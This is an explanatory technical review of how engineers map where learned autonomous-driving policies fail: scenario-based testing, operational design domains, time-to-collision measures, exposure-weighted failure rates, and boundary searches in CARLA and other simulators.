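# Mapping when learned driving models behave well or badly, and using the map to justify trust in autonomous vehicles

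## What does it mean to know when a driving model behaves well?

A driving policy is the function that turns an automated vehicle's sensor data, or a description of the surrounding scene, into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Engineers also call it the controller or the driving model. Developers increasingly learn this function from data by fitting the weights of a large neural network to recorded or simulated driving. Such a policy can have a good average record and still fail regularly in one kind of situation, such as low sun, standing water or a narrow gap in oncoming traffic. Knowing when it behaves well means knowing which kinds of situations it fails in, how often it fails in them and how often the vehicle will meet them.

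Manufacturers have shown the safety of driver assistance, where a person stays in charge, by driving many test kilometres on closed tracks and public roads. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) argues that this method becomes unaffordable at higher levels of automation. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem as the "approval trap", in which proving safety statistically by distance alone would need more driving than time and money allow. Both papers favour testing by scenario, in which engineers vary the driving situation and record what the vehicle does each time. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. A condition is any measurable property of the situation, such as fog density, the width of the free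 corridor or the time gap between oncoming cars.

### Three kinds of learned policy

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes several layers of an automated vehicle. Localisation finds the vehicle's position on a digital map. Perception detects other road users and predicts their movements. Planning produces a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, acceleration and braking.

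One design places a learned planner behind a separate perception layer. The planner receives the map and a list of detected objects with their positions and speeds. Low sun can harm the planner's performance only through errors in that list, such as when perception misses a cyclist or places her two metres from where she is. Scholtes and colleagues conclude that engineers can test a planning function with roads, signs and traffic alone, whereas roadside structures and the weather can interfere with a perception function.

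An end-to-end policy maps camera images or other sensor data to a path within one learned system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe end-to-end deep learning as increasingly predominant in planning. In such a system, a change in the light can alter the path without first changing a list of detected objects. An engineer who sees the vehicle brake late often has no intermediate record to show whether the system missed a pedestrian or misjudged one.

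Developers build a vision-language-action policy by taking a network already trained on large collections of images and text and extending it to produce a path or commands. Many of these policies also output a written description of the scene or a reason for the manoeuvre. Evaluators can check this text against the driving, but plausible text does not prove that the computation behind the path followed the same reasoning.

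No one can read the code of any of the three and find the conditions in which it performs badly. In a conventional program, an engineer can look for the line that lowers the speed when visibility drops below 50 metres. A neural network's code defines how signals pass between layers and how training adjusts the weights. Its behaviour in fog depends on many weights together, and usually no single weight represents fog. The same input normally gives the same output, but two moments that look identical to a person differ in sensor noise, and the policy may treat them differently.

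Conventional safety engineering's assumption that a team can remove every error it finds also fails. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres with a longitudinal error of at most one metre. No current perception system meets this requirement with certainty, and enough testing will always turn up a violation. The paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and hands control back to the driver when those conditions end. The remaining option for such a system, and for any learned policy, is to test it in chosen conditions and measure how often it fails.

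### From a phrase to a test

A scenario is a short driving situation, including the road, the weather, and other road users and their movements. Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail for describing scenarios and illustrate them all with the same example.

At the functional level, the example is described in words as a car following a truck through a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. Experts can discuss its hazards in ordinary language and vary the scenario by swapping terms, such as "straight road" for "curve".

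The logical level replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range. The curve becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, and each vehicle gets a position along the lane. The word "follows" becomes an inequality requiring the truck's position to be greater than the car's. Engineers can also add a probability distribution for each range and correlations between ranges, because wide curves and wide lanes may occur together. For example, the radius might range from 400 to 1,200 metres, the gap from 10 to 80 metres and the car's speed from 80 to 130 km/h.

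At the concrete level every quantity has one value: a radius of 600 metres, a gap of 40 metres, the car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the truck at 22 (79 km/h). Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a track. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), adding pass and fail criteria turns it into a test case.

A single logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even a coarse grid of ten conditions with five values each gives almost ten million combinations. The choice of conditions therefore matters as much as the number of tests. Werling and colleagues use the same three levels. They begin with functional scenarios in words and drawings and attach intervals to estimate how often each occurs. Later they replace the intervals with joint distributions and draw concrete scenarios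 from them for simulation. In the first step they leave out conditions that only make a failure more likely, because including them all would make the list of hazards unmanageable. In their example, rain raises the chance of weak braking but does not belong in the description of the resulting collision.

### Listing the conditions

An engineer who has never thought of wet leaves will not test for them, so several groups have built checklists. The six-layer model came out of PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation, and Scholtes and colleagues extended it to cities. Its layers are:

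1. the road network and permanent traffic guidance, including markings, signs and potholes
2. roadside structures such as buildings, trees and guardrails
3. temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks or a fallen tree
4. dynamic objects, which include parked cars and pedestrians standing still as well as moving traffic
5. environmental conditions, among them rain, fog, wind, icy roads, street lighting and the position of the sun
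6. digital information, including radio messages between vehicles and the current state of traffic lights

Under the model's strict sorting rules, a lane marking under snow belongs to layer 3 if the snow covers it throughout the scenario, and to layer 4 if the snow is gradually hiding it. For testing a policy, it matters more that the model deliberately describes the world without reference to any one vehicle. It lists the sun's position and whether there is fog, but not what fog or traffic hides from a particular road user. It also leaves out sun glare in a camera, which depends on the sun's height, the vehicle's heading and how the camera is mounted. A tester has to derive glare from these before counting how often it occurs.

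A second list, the operational design domain (ODD), sets limits by stating the conditions for which the developer designed a driving system. Werling and colleagues sketch one for a traffic-jam system: German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day or night and in tunnels, but not in rain or at roadworks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published ISO 34503 for writing down such limits. The standard sorts conditions into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and provides for statements that include, exclude or qualify them. BSI, the British standards body, now offers guidance on applying it in *PAS 1883* (2025).

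ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of real-world conditions where an operator wants to deploy the vehicle, and from the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. An operator may want to deploy a system in a town with frequent fog even though the system's ODD excludes fog. The standard then calls for measures against the added risk, such as a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. It also calls for tests outside the ODD to make sure that nobody can use the system where its designers did not intend it to drive.

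An ODD states where a policy is meant to operate, but the policy can perform badly even far inside those limits. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), of the automated-truck company Torc Robotics, object in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that such specifications describe where a system may operate but not what it must be able to do there. They set out 21 behaviours and combine them with the conditions of the six layers. This turns "change lanes", which is too vague to test, into "change lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second target gap", a competency that a vehicle either has or lacks when measured against stated limits.

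### Measuring the driving

An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with recorded driving. At each moment, the tester gives the policy the recorded sensor data and measures the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. The recording then continues regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, whether in a simulator, on a track or on the road.

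The difference matters because errors accumulate. Suppose a policy steers one degree off course at 20 metres per second. After one second the vehicle is 35 centimetres from the recorded path. An open-loop test measures this same small deviation repeatedly because each prediction starts from the human driver's position. In a closed loop without correction, the vehicle's centre reaches the edge of a 3.5-metre lane after five seconds. Open-loop tests can also penalise harmless behaviour, such as waiting a moment longer than the human driver behind a parked van. But closed-loop tests require a more capable simulator, in which other road users react believably to the ego vehicle. An end-to-end policy also needs artificial sensor images, whereas a planner that takes detected objects as input needs only their movements.

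Crashes are too rare to serve as the only outcome in either kind of test, so researchers use surrogate safety measures, which register danger short of a crash. Navarro, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ScenarioCharacterization*, a software toolkit for recorded traffic, include several of them. Two recur throughout the field. Take an ego vehicle that approaches a slower vehicle ahead, with a gap d between them and a closing speed Δv, the difference of their speeds. The time to collision is the time until contact if neither changes speed:

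TTC = d / Δv

The required deceleration is the constant braking that just avoids contact, if the vehicle ahead holds its speed and braking starts at once:

a = Δv² / (2d)

In the concrete scenario above, the car closes on the truck at 8 metres per second across 40 metres. The time to collision is 5 seconds, and the required deceleration is 0.8 metres per second squared, which is gentle. At a gap of 10 metres, the time to collision is 1.25 seconds and the required deceleration is 3.2 metres per second squared.

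Time to collision (TTC) and required deceleration can rank situations differently. Since a = Δv / (2 × TTC), a time to collision of 2 seconds requires braking at 1.25 metres per second squared if the closing speed is 5 metres per second, but at 5 metres per second squared if it is 20. A car can brake at 5 metres per second squared on dry asphalt but not on ice. Both measures also miss some dangers. A car following three metres behind a truck at the same speed has no closing speed, so its time to collision is infinite and its required deceleration is zero. Navarro and colleagues therefore also record the time headway, which is how long the following vehicle takes to reach the point the leading one has just passed.

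### Exposure and conditional failure

Once a tester has fixed what counts as a failure, whether a collision or a required deceleration above some limit, the average record splits into parts. Let the conditions c divide all encounters into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Then

P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

where the sum runs over all the classes. P(c) is the exposure, the share of encounters in which condition c holds. P(failure | c) is the conditional failure rate, the probability of the failure given that condition.

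Two hypothetical controllers each fail in 0.1% of encounters on a test route where 5% of encounters have sun glare. Controller A fails at the same rate with or without glare, while Controller B fails in 0.05% of clear encounters and 1.05% of those with glare.

| Controller | Failure rate, clear | Failure rate, glare | Overall, 5% glare | Overall, 30% glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
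| B | 0.05% | 1.05% | 0.10% | 0.35% |

On the test route, where glare makes up 5% of encounters, B's overall rate is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1.05% = 0.1%. Where glare makes up 30% of encounters, the same controller's rate is 0.7 × 0.05% + 0.3 × 1.05% = 0.35%. The overall rate depends on the route as well as the controller, so only the conditional rates might hold elsewhere.

B fails less often than A wherever glare makes up less than 5% of encounters, so its failures in glare don't make it the worse controller. If an operator could reliably keep B off the road in low sun, it would fail half as often as A. No such restriction would help A, because its failures follow no known condition. However, it takes many encounters to tell the two apart. In 10,000 encounters on the test route, each controller fails about ten times. The difference shows in the 500 encounters with glare, where we would expect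 about five failures from B and one or none from A.

A conditional rate applies in a new town only to the extent that its class describes the same conditions there. If the testers measured B's 1.05% on dry roads, but low sun in the new town mostly falls on wet, reflecting asphalt, then "glare" covers two different conditions and needs to be split. Werling and colleagues similarly advise that when one factor influences several steps leading to an injury, analysts estimating risk should either assume the worse values or break the scenario into smaller ones.

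They also extend the product to harm. For a sudden event, such as another car cutting in, they multiply the hourly rate of the scenario by the probability of hazardous behaviour in it, then by the probability of a collision and of an injury. For a lasting situation, such as following a truck, they replace the first two factors with the share of driving time spent in it and the policy's rate of hazardous behaviour during that time. The total over all scenarios must stay below a limit they derive from the injury rates of human drivers.

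The same arithmetic applies to backup sensors. Werling and colleagues describe a vehicle that brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. If each sensor misses 0.2% of pedestrians and the sensors fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian in about 1.2 of every 100,000 encounters. But if all the misses fall in the 5% of encounters with fog, each sensor misses 4% of pedestrians there and still 0.2% overall. At least two then miss the same pedestrian in about 23 of every 100,000 encounters, even if the sensors fail independently of each other within the fog.

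### Warranted trust and felt trust

Trust in a system is warranted when the evidence about its behaviour supports relying on it. The evidence on B would warrant trust on a clear morning, but much less when the sun is low ahead. The trust people feel has other sources, such as a smooth ride or a long run of uneventful trips. A passenger who has ridden in B on a hundred clear mornings may trust it just as much on the first evening with glare.

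Whether trust in a vehicle is warranted and whether people actually trust it require separate evidence. Simulations, track and road tests, defect investigations, recalls and studies of why a policy fails all bear on whether trust is warranted. Developers bring such material together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Learning what passengers believe requires experiments with human participants. These can also show whether a person's trust is calibrated, which means that it rises and falls with what the system can actually do in the situation at hand. ISO expects that defining a system's capabilities and limits, and communicating them clearly to the end user, will lead to "informed safety". Engineers can define those limits, but even a complete list of the conditions in which the system performs poorly would not show whether people who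 have been told about them rely on the vehicle to the right degree.

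## At what point does good driving turn into bad driving?

In the comparison of Controllers A and B, sun glare was either present or absent, so two failure rates described each controller. Many other conditions, such as corridor width, vary continuously. A policy that drives cleanly through a 3.5-metre corridor may scrape a parked car at 2.5 metres, so its failure rate in "narrow corridors" would depend on which widths the tester chose. A tester can avoid this by looking for the failure boundary, the width at which the policy's behaviour changes from mostly acceptable to mostly unacceptable.

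### Sweeping one condition

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) looked for such boundaries in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They tested six learned policies and a rule-based program, the "expert", which reads the positions of objects directly from the simulator. Each of their seven scenario families varies one factor and holds the rest of the scene constant. In the "Charger gauntlet" family, two Dodge Chargers parked on opposite shoulders leave a corridor that narrows in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to zero. Each policy drove each width three times, with a different random traffic seed each time.

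Every run ends in success or failure. To turn these outcomes into a boundary, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 in the shape of an S:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the corridor width, P(x) is the probability of success at that width, and β sets how steep the curve is. At x = x* the exponent is zero and P is one half, so x* is the boundary. If β were 10 per metre, the policy would succeed 88% of the time in a corridor 20 centimetres wider than the boundary and 12% of the time in one 20 centimetres narrower. For a factor that makes passing harder as it grows, such as how far an obstacle sticks out into the lane, the sign in the exponent changes.

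Sometimes all the failures lie on one side of a certain width and all the successes on the other. The data then don't determine a slope, so the researchers report the two neighbouring widths between which the outcome changes and take their midpoint as the boundary. If a policy behaves the same way at every width, they report no boundary.

A fitted boundary comes with a 95% interval, calculated using the bootstrap. The researchers draw at random from the runs at each width, allowing the same run to come up more than once, and fit the curve again. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the fitted boundaries form the interval.

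Tests in CARLA need repeated runs because the simulator can give different results for the same scenario. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, including twice with an identical command, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, when the physics engine diverged. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* that CARLA can also produce different sensor data for the same simulated state, so they ran every test case five times and counted how often each outcome occurred.

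Three runs per width are still few. A policy with a 50% chance of getting through would pass all three runs one time in eight. Resampling three passes always gives three passes, so the bootstrap interval would not reflect the uncertainty at that width. More runs near each boundary would help, but testing all seven policies already takes about 220 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Attempting the passage and completing it

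A policy can go wrong by attempting a gap it cannot get through or by refusing one it could. Bulat and colleagues therefore fit two curves for each policy, one for commitment (the probability that it attempts the passage) and one for competence (the probability that it passes without contact). The table gives the width at which each curve crosses one half on the Charger gauntlet and the results at the four narrowest widths, which the researchers count as blocked.

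| Policy | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Mean driving score, blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | none, always attempts | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | none, always attempts | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

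TFv6, which combines a wide camera with lidar and radar, stops attempting the corridor at almost the same width at which it stops getting through. The two boundaries differ by two centimetres, which is too little to be meaningful when their intervals run from 2.59 to 3.06 metres and from 2.59 to 3.14. TFv6 stopped in all twelve blocked runs, but it also did not attempt the corridor in 8 of the 24 runs in which it was wide enough.

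BridgeDrive plans its path with a diffusion model, a generative method that refines random noise step by step. It needs a corridor about as wide as TFv6 does to pass cleanly. TFv6 stops when it cannot pass, but BridgeDrive never does. It attempted even the fully closed corridor and pushed one parked car up to 55 metres. A test that counted only clean passes would rate the two policies about equally between the parked cars, despite this difference.

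HiP-AD, a policy with six cameras, gets through narrower gaps than TFv6, but when the gap is between 2.19 and 2.51 metres, it usually tries to pass and usually fails to do so cleanly. The seventh policy, PlanT 2.0, works from a list of objects instead of sensor data. Its behaviour depended on which saved version the researchers loaded. One version stopped in 3 of the 12 blocked runs, and two others stopped in none.

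### How contact can score higher than stopping

Benchmarks built on CARLA rank policies by a driving score. According to Li and colleagues, the score in version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each incident. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

Suppose two parked cars block a corridor 40% of the way along a route. A policy that stops in front of them and stays there scores 40. One that pushes through, hits one car and finishes the route scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. If it hits both cars, it scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 36. Whether stopping scores higher than ramming therefore depends on where the blockage is and how many collisions the simulator counts.

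In the gauntlet, policies that never stopped scored both above and below policies that did. In the fully closed corridor with one seed, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive made contact but continued past the blockage and scored 54.5. Averaged over all the blocked widths, SimLingo had the highest score of any policy and BridgeDrive the lowest, though neither ever stopped.

Bulat and colleagues propose a second measure, decision accuracy, which requires knowing what the policy should have done. Their software measures the free width in each variant and labels it passable or blocked, and then checks in the simulator that every object stands where it should. The limit is 2.30 metres, which is the car's body width of 1.84 metres plus an allowance for the mirrors and a safety margin on each side. Decision accuracy averages two rates:

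DA = ½ × [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)]

A policy that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. TFv6 refused eight times on the gauntlet, so it scored at most ½ × (16/24 + 12/12) = 0.83.

The expert's decision accuracy, averaged over the three families in which stopping is sometimes right, was 0.74 (interval 0.67 to 0.81). TFv6 was the most accurate learned policy, at 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68). BridgeDrive had the lowest decision accuracy, 0.26, but the fourth-highest driving score. TF++ had the lowest driving score and a decision accuracy of 0.49.

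Decision accuracy counts a refusal and a collision as the same error on a passable width, although a collision is much worse for a passenger. The 2.30-metre limit for passable widths is also a convention. One version of PlanT 2.0 drove through the 2.07-metre corridor without contact in all three runs, although the correct decision under that limit was to stop. Counting that width as passable changed the order in the middle of the ranking, but the expert and TFv6 stayed at the top, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed at the bottom.

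### Waiting for a gap in traffic

In two other families, the ego vehicle must turn left at a junction across one lane of oncoming cars. One family varies the speed of those cars, and the other varies their spacing. Both change the time gap available for the turn.

Bulat and colleagues judge whether such a gap is large enough from the traffic that actually occurred, rather than by a fixed width. They calculate the gap as the median time between successive cars minus the median time a car spends in the ego vehicle's path. In the family that varies speed, crossing from a standstill takes 2.02 seconds at the vehicle's peak acceleration, so with a half-second margin, a gap of at least 2.52 seconds counts as usable. A vehicle already rolling needs 1.00 second plus the same margin, so a gap shorter than 1.50 seconds counts as one to wait for. They score gaps between these two limits separately.

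These limits are lenient towards a policy that goes instead of waiting. The peak acceleration is 7.04 metres per second squared, which, if sustained, would take a car from 0 to 100 km/h in about four seconds. Even so, the learned policies seldom waited. Of the 29 gaps that required waiting, the expert waited at 13, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and every other learned policy at none. TF++ had stopped in front of every blocked corridor, so its reliable stopping for a parked car did not carry over to moving traffic.

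Every policy entered every usable gap. The expert always crossed cleanly, but most of the learned policies did not cross cleanly at some of the gaps. HiP-AD did not cross cleanly in any of its six usable gaps in the spacing family. For TFv6 in the speed family, the fitted competence boundary is 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61. The interval covers most of the tested range because the policy collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones, so the tests did not really locate a boundary.

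### The same width with different obstacles

SimLingo, a policy built on a vision-language model, needs a corridor of 3.38 metres to pass the parked Chargers, the widest of any policy. In another family, where a vending machine stands on the left kerb and two street barriers close in from the right, SimLingo passes cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any policy. HiP-AD needs only 2.51 metres between the parked cars, but 2.85 metres between the vending machine and the barriers, more than any other policy tested there. If a developer wrote "needs 2.5 metres" into HiP-AD's list of limits, that would be right for the parked cars but not for the vending machine and barriers.

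In a third family, the vending machine stands at the edge of the lane and sticks out 49 to 68 centimetres into it, leaving at least 2.32 metres free. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. So did SimLingo, as well as TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from the expert's demonstrations. TF++ hit it in three runs, passed cleanly in eight and did not pass it in the other 25. Yet TF++ had a lower driving score than the expert, 50.8 against 63.5.

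Bulat and colleagues added two waste bins to the vending machine on an otherwise open road. TFv6 refused 20 of 36 runs, beginning with variants in which nothing stuck out into the lane, and passed cleanly in every run only when the objects stuck out furthest. A logistic curve can't both rise and fall, so fitting one here would give a number that misdescribes the policy.

The researchers then varied the object but kept the geometry fixed. Each of the fourteen objects, among them a mailbox, a trampoline and a dog house, stuck out half a metre and left about eight metres free. TFv6 passed twelve of them cleanly every time but refused the vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. Four refusals in 42 runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the kind of object affects how TFv6 drives, apart from the space it takes up.

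In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) study such changes on a larger scale. They argue that CARLA benchmarks usually test policies on scenarios from training, so a policy may succeed from memory. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard scenario, and the other changes one thing, such as an obstacle's appearance or how it blocks the road. The 17 new kinds of scenario include crossing animals and a completely blocked road. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models that uses the benchmark, explains that the road geometry, starting points, traffic and driving task stay the same within a pair, so a difference in performance comes from the change.

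According to Bulat and colleagues, leading policies lose 22.8% of their success rate on average on the changed routes. If this is the relative change that *BLUE* defines, a policy that completes 80% of the standard routes would complete about 62% of the changed ones. The paired design shows that a change does harm, but not where the harm begins. Gerstenecker and colleagues also use a rule-based expert to check that a scenario is solvable. On the vending-machine family above, this check would have wrongly marked every variant as unsolvable, because the expert never got through.

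### Searching several conditions at once

A grid of twelve values for each of four conditions, with three runs per point, would take 62,208 runs per policy. Researchers who want to know how conditions act together therefore test selected points and estimate the rest from the results.

One way to find the boundary between good and bad driving is to train a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the result of a slow simulation. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from 2019, in which Batsch and colleagues used Gaussian-process classification. This method starts from tested scenarios labelled pass or fail, assumes that similar scenarios tend to share a label, and estimates the probability of failure for every untested scenario. The estimates are more certain close to tested scenarios. The boundary runs where the probability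 is one half. Batsch and colleagues chose which scenarios to test by random sampling and by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the scenarios evenly over the range of each condition.

Evolutionary search creates new tests by altering and recombining the most dangerous scenarios found so far, then keeps the most dangerous results. In 2018, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues added decision trees to this process while testing a system that brakes for pedestrians. A decision tree splits the tested scenarios at thresholds in variables such as a pedestrian's speed or starting position, until each group contains mostly dangerous or mostly harmless cases. The search then concentrated on the dangerous groups. The thresholds also gave engineers readable descriptions of dangerous conditions instead of a list of separate failures.

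Two later tools show the boundary in other ways. DeepJanus (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs, one of which the system handles correctly and the other wrongly. For a lane-keeping network, the two inputs may be road shapes that differ by a slight bend. Many such pairs trace the boundary between good and bad behaviour. DeepHyperion (Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2021) draws a map whose axes are properties a person can interpret, such as how sharply a road bends. It searches for tests to fill every cell of the map and keeps in each cell the test that brought the system closest to failure or furthest beyond it. An engineer can then see which combinations of properties go with failures and which the search never reached.

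Recent work has put more effort into covering and measuring the dangerous part of the space. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, objects that Batsch and colleagues separated only crashes from non-crashes and so overlooked near-crashes. Zhou started from 143 crashes between passenger cars in a Chinese database, chose the most common type, the rear-end collision, and described it by the speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the braking of the car in front. Dividing the range of each of these four variables into steps gave 60,480 concrete scenarios.

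Baidu Apollo, a modular driving system, controlled the rear car. Zhou defines its performance boundary as the scenarios in which it avoids a crash but the time to collision falls to half a second or less. The search repeatedly breaks up part of a scenario and rebuilds it. It usually keeps the more dangerous version but sometimes accepts a milder one to avoid getting stuck on a single kind of crash. The search found 97% of the crash scenarios, 92% of the near-crashes and 84% of all safety-critical scenarios, which Zhou defines as those with a time to collision of two seconds or less.

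Wu and colleagues measured the size of a dangerous region. They tested a commercial simulator's built-in driving software by having another car cut in ahead, varying the initial gap, the other car's speed and the duration of its lane change. They repeatedly divided this three-dimensional space into smaller parts, prioritising those with both safe and hazardous results because the boundary must run through them. They then drew a box around the hazardous points in each part and merged boxes that overlapped or came from the same larger part. Each side of the final box is a range of one condition, so an engineer can read off the box's limits and calculate its volume.

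The search stopped after 2,750 tests, when a surrogate model trained on some of the results predicted the rest well and the rest covered at least 80% of the space. For comparison, the researchers ran a full grid of 27,000 tests. The method scored 0.91 on a scale that rewards a box for covering the true region and penalizes it for extending beyond that region. An older clustering method scored 0.63 with the same test results. Targeted search matters more as the number of conditions grows. In an artificial test with four dimensions, the hazardous regions filled about 4 parts in 100,000 of the space, so 30,000 random tests would hit them about once on average.

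Dangerous regions are seldom box-shaped. The hazardous cut-ins suited the method because they happened to form a roughly rectangular block. The score compares the box the method finds with a box drawn around the true region, so for a circular region even a perfect score would leave 21% of the box's area safe. A developer who banned the whole box would rule out that much harmless driving. The volume also does not give the probability of failure on the road, which depends on how often each combination occurs.

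Wu and colleagues go further and suggest that engineers need to analyse only one scenario from each region, because the others fail for the same reason. Their evidence is that in the two most distant scenarios in their one region, the software braked only when the other car had almost finished cutting in. This makes the shortcut reasonable to try, but two cases from one region don't establish a rule.

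A search for failures can also produce crashes that no driver could have avoided, which reveal nothing about the policy. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, aim at what they call the boundary band, situations that are physically solvable but in which the policy still fails. Their method trains the surrounding vehicles to maximise a learned estimate of the ego vehicle's risk while a second score for physical feasibility stays above a chosen threshold. For a car behind another, the second score starts from the smallest gap at which braking alone can prevent contact. If both cars can brake equally hard, at a, and the rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f, that gap is

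d = (v_r² − v_f²) / (2a)

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is behind one travelling at 10, and both brake at 8 metres per second squared, they need a gap of at least 18.75 metres to avoid a collision by braking alone. The method then allows for steering, which may still prevent a collision at a smaller gap. The standard for "solvable" is demanding because the formula assumes that the vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as they physically can. Ruan and colleagues report collision rates 6.2 percentage points higher with this method, while the scenarios remained physically valid.

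### Four autopilots at the moment of decision

Li and colleagues calculate the point at which a policy's decision should change, then test around that point. For example, a car approaching a crossing where it must give way can wait safely if its braking distance is shorter than the distance to the crossing. It can go safely if it will have left the crossing before the next car arrives. If it needs four seconds to clear the crossing and the speed limit on the other road is 8 metres per second, the next car must be at least 32 metres away. A third condition is that the car must have enough room to stop behind any stationary car beyond the crossing.

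The researchers measured how quickly each policy accelerates and brakes, and used this to calculate the shortest distances at which it could still go safely. They then varied the distances around these values in four situations: merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. A safe course of action existed in every case, so each collision counts against the policy. The same policy drove both the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle.

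They tested four end-to-end policies: InterFuser, MILE, LMDrive and Transfuser, an earlier model in the line that led to TFv6. Except in situations that a policy handled badly throughout, the problems clustered where it switched from waiting to going. Its behaviour was also least repeatable there. In one merging case, five runs of InterFuser produced four outcomes: safe waiting, a safe merge and two kinds of collision. Outcomes were more stable when the other cars were very near or very far away.

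A decision tree would reduce such results to rules. One rule can be read directly from the runs in which InterFuser approaches the merge at 4 metres per second:

*If the arriving car starts more than 5 but less than 10 metres from the merge point, and the stationary car stands at least 40 metres beyond it, InterFuser merges and the arriving car hits it.*

The published results contain 65 runs that meet both conditions, all with the arriving car at 7.5 metres. The predicted collision occurred in 64 of them, so the rule has an error rate of 1.5%. The rule was derived from these same runs, so its error rate on new runs could be higher. The second condition is essential, because InterFuser waited safely in all ten runs where the stationary car stood directly at the merge point or 2.3 metres beyond it. A tester who varied only the arriving car's distance would have found a dangerous range or none,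 depending on where the stationary car stood.

When the arriving car is closer, no simple rule fits the results. With that car 4.2 metres away, InterFuser had a collision in all five runs when the stationary car was 200 metres beyond the merge point, in none at 280 metres and in four at 400 metres. All four policies also failed at least one test after passing a harder version of it. For example, with the arriving car 25 metres away, InterFuser merged safely when the stationary car was 240 metres ahead, but had a collision in one of five runs at 280 metres, where it had more room. A tester who assumes that everything on the easy side of a boundary is safe would miss such failures.

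Li and colleagues compared these results with their earlier tests of four modular systems: Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into two simulators. Both groups had collisions and broke traffic rules. Three of the modular systems waited safely at the yield sign, but none of the end-to-end policies ever did. All four end-to-end policies failed an easier test after passing a harder one, as did Apollo but no other modular system. Three of the end-to-end policies never changed lanes, even when it was safe, and LMDrive did not do so even on an empty road.

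Tests near a boundary can also make a policy look better than it is. InterFuser and MILE nearly always cleared the junction safely when the light turned yellow, but further tests showed that both policies also drive through a light that is already red. They had passed the difficult yellow-light tests because they don't reliably stop for traffic lights.

The Leaderboard revealed different weaknesses, exposing the red-light violations but no collisions at merges for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive. It also counted accidents regardless of fault, and Li and colleagues attribute 25 of 104 accidents in ordinary traffic to the surrounding vehicles. Transfuser ranked second, although it had caused the most accidents of the four in ordinary traffic. None of these policies exceeded 6.5 metres per second (23 km/h), so the results do not show where their boundaries would lie at normal city speeds.

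### Retraining moves the boundary

A boundary applies to only one saved version of a policy. The three versions of PlanT 2.0 that Bulat and colleagues tested had decision accuracies of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.50, and their competence boundaries in the speed family ranged from 4.50 to 5.12 seconds. Developers often retrain their policies, usually to fix a failure found in testing. Ruan and colleagues, for instance, report fewer crashes after further training on scenarios from their boundary band, but a lower crash rate alone does not show which other decisions the training changed.

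Bulat and colleagues checked this on a warehouse robot, in a different simulator whose runs repeat exactly. The robot drives through gaps between shelves and stacks of cartons. Some gaps are too narrow for it, but a neighbouring aisle is always open. The researchers trained the robot's policy further on demonstrations from two families of gaps and kept a third, stacked cartons, for testing.

Before the extra training, the robot passed cleanly through only 11 of 35 passable gaps between the cartons, but it stopped in all 15 runs at blocked gaps. After the researchers retrained the whole network, it passed cleanly through all 35 but drove into the cartons in all 15 blocked runs. Its average decision accuracy over the three families rose from 0.34 to 0.50, which would have looked like progress without the separate counts for passable and blocked gaps. The experiment covers one robot and one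 retraining method, so it does not establish that a car would fail in the same way. It does mean that a developer who retrains a policy to fix one boundary has to measure the others again.

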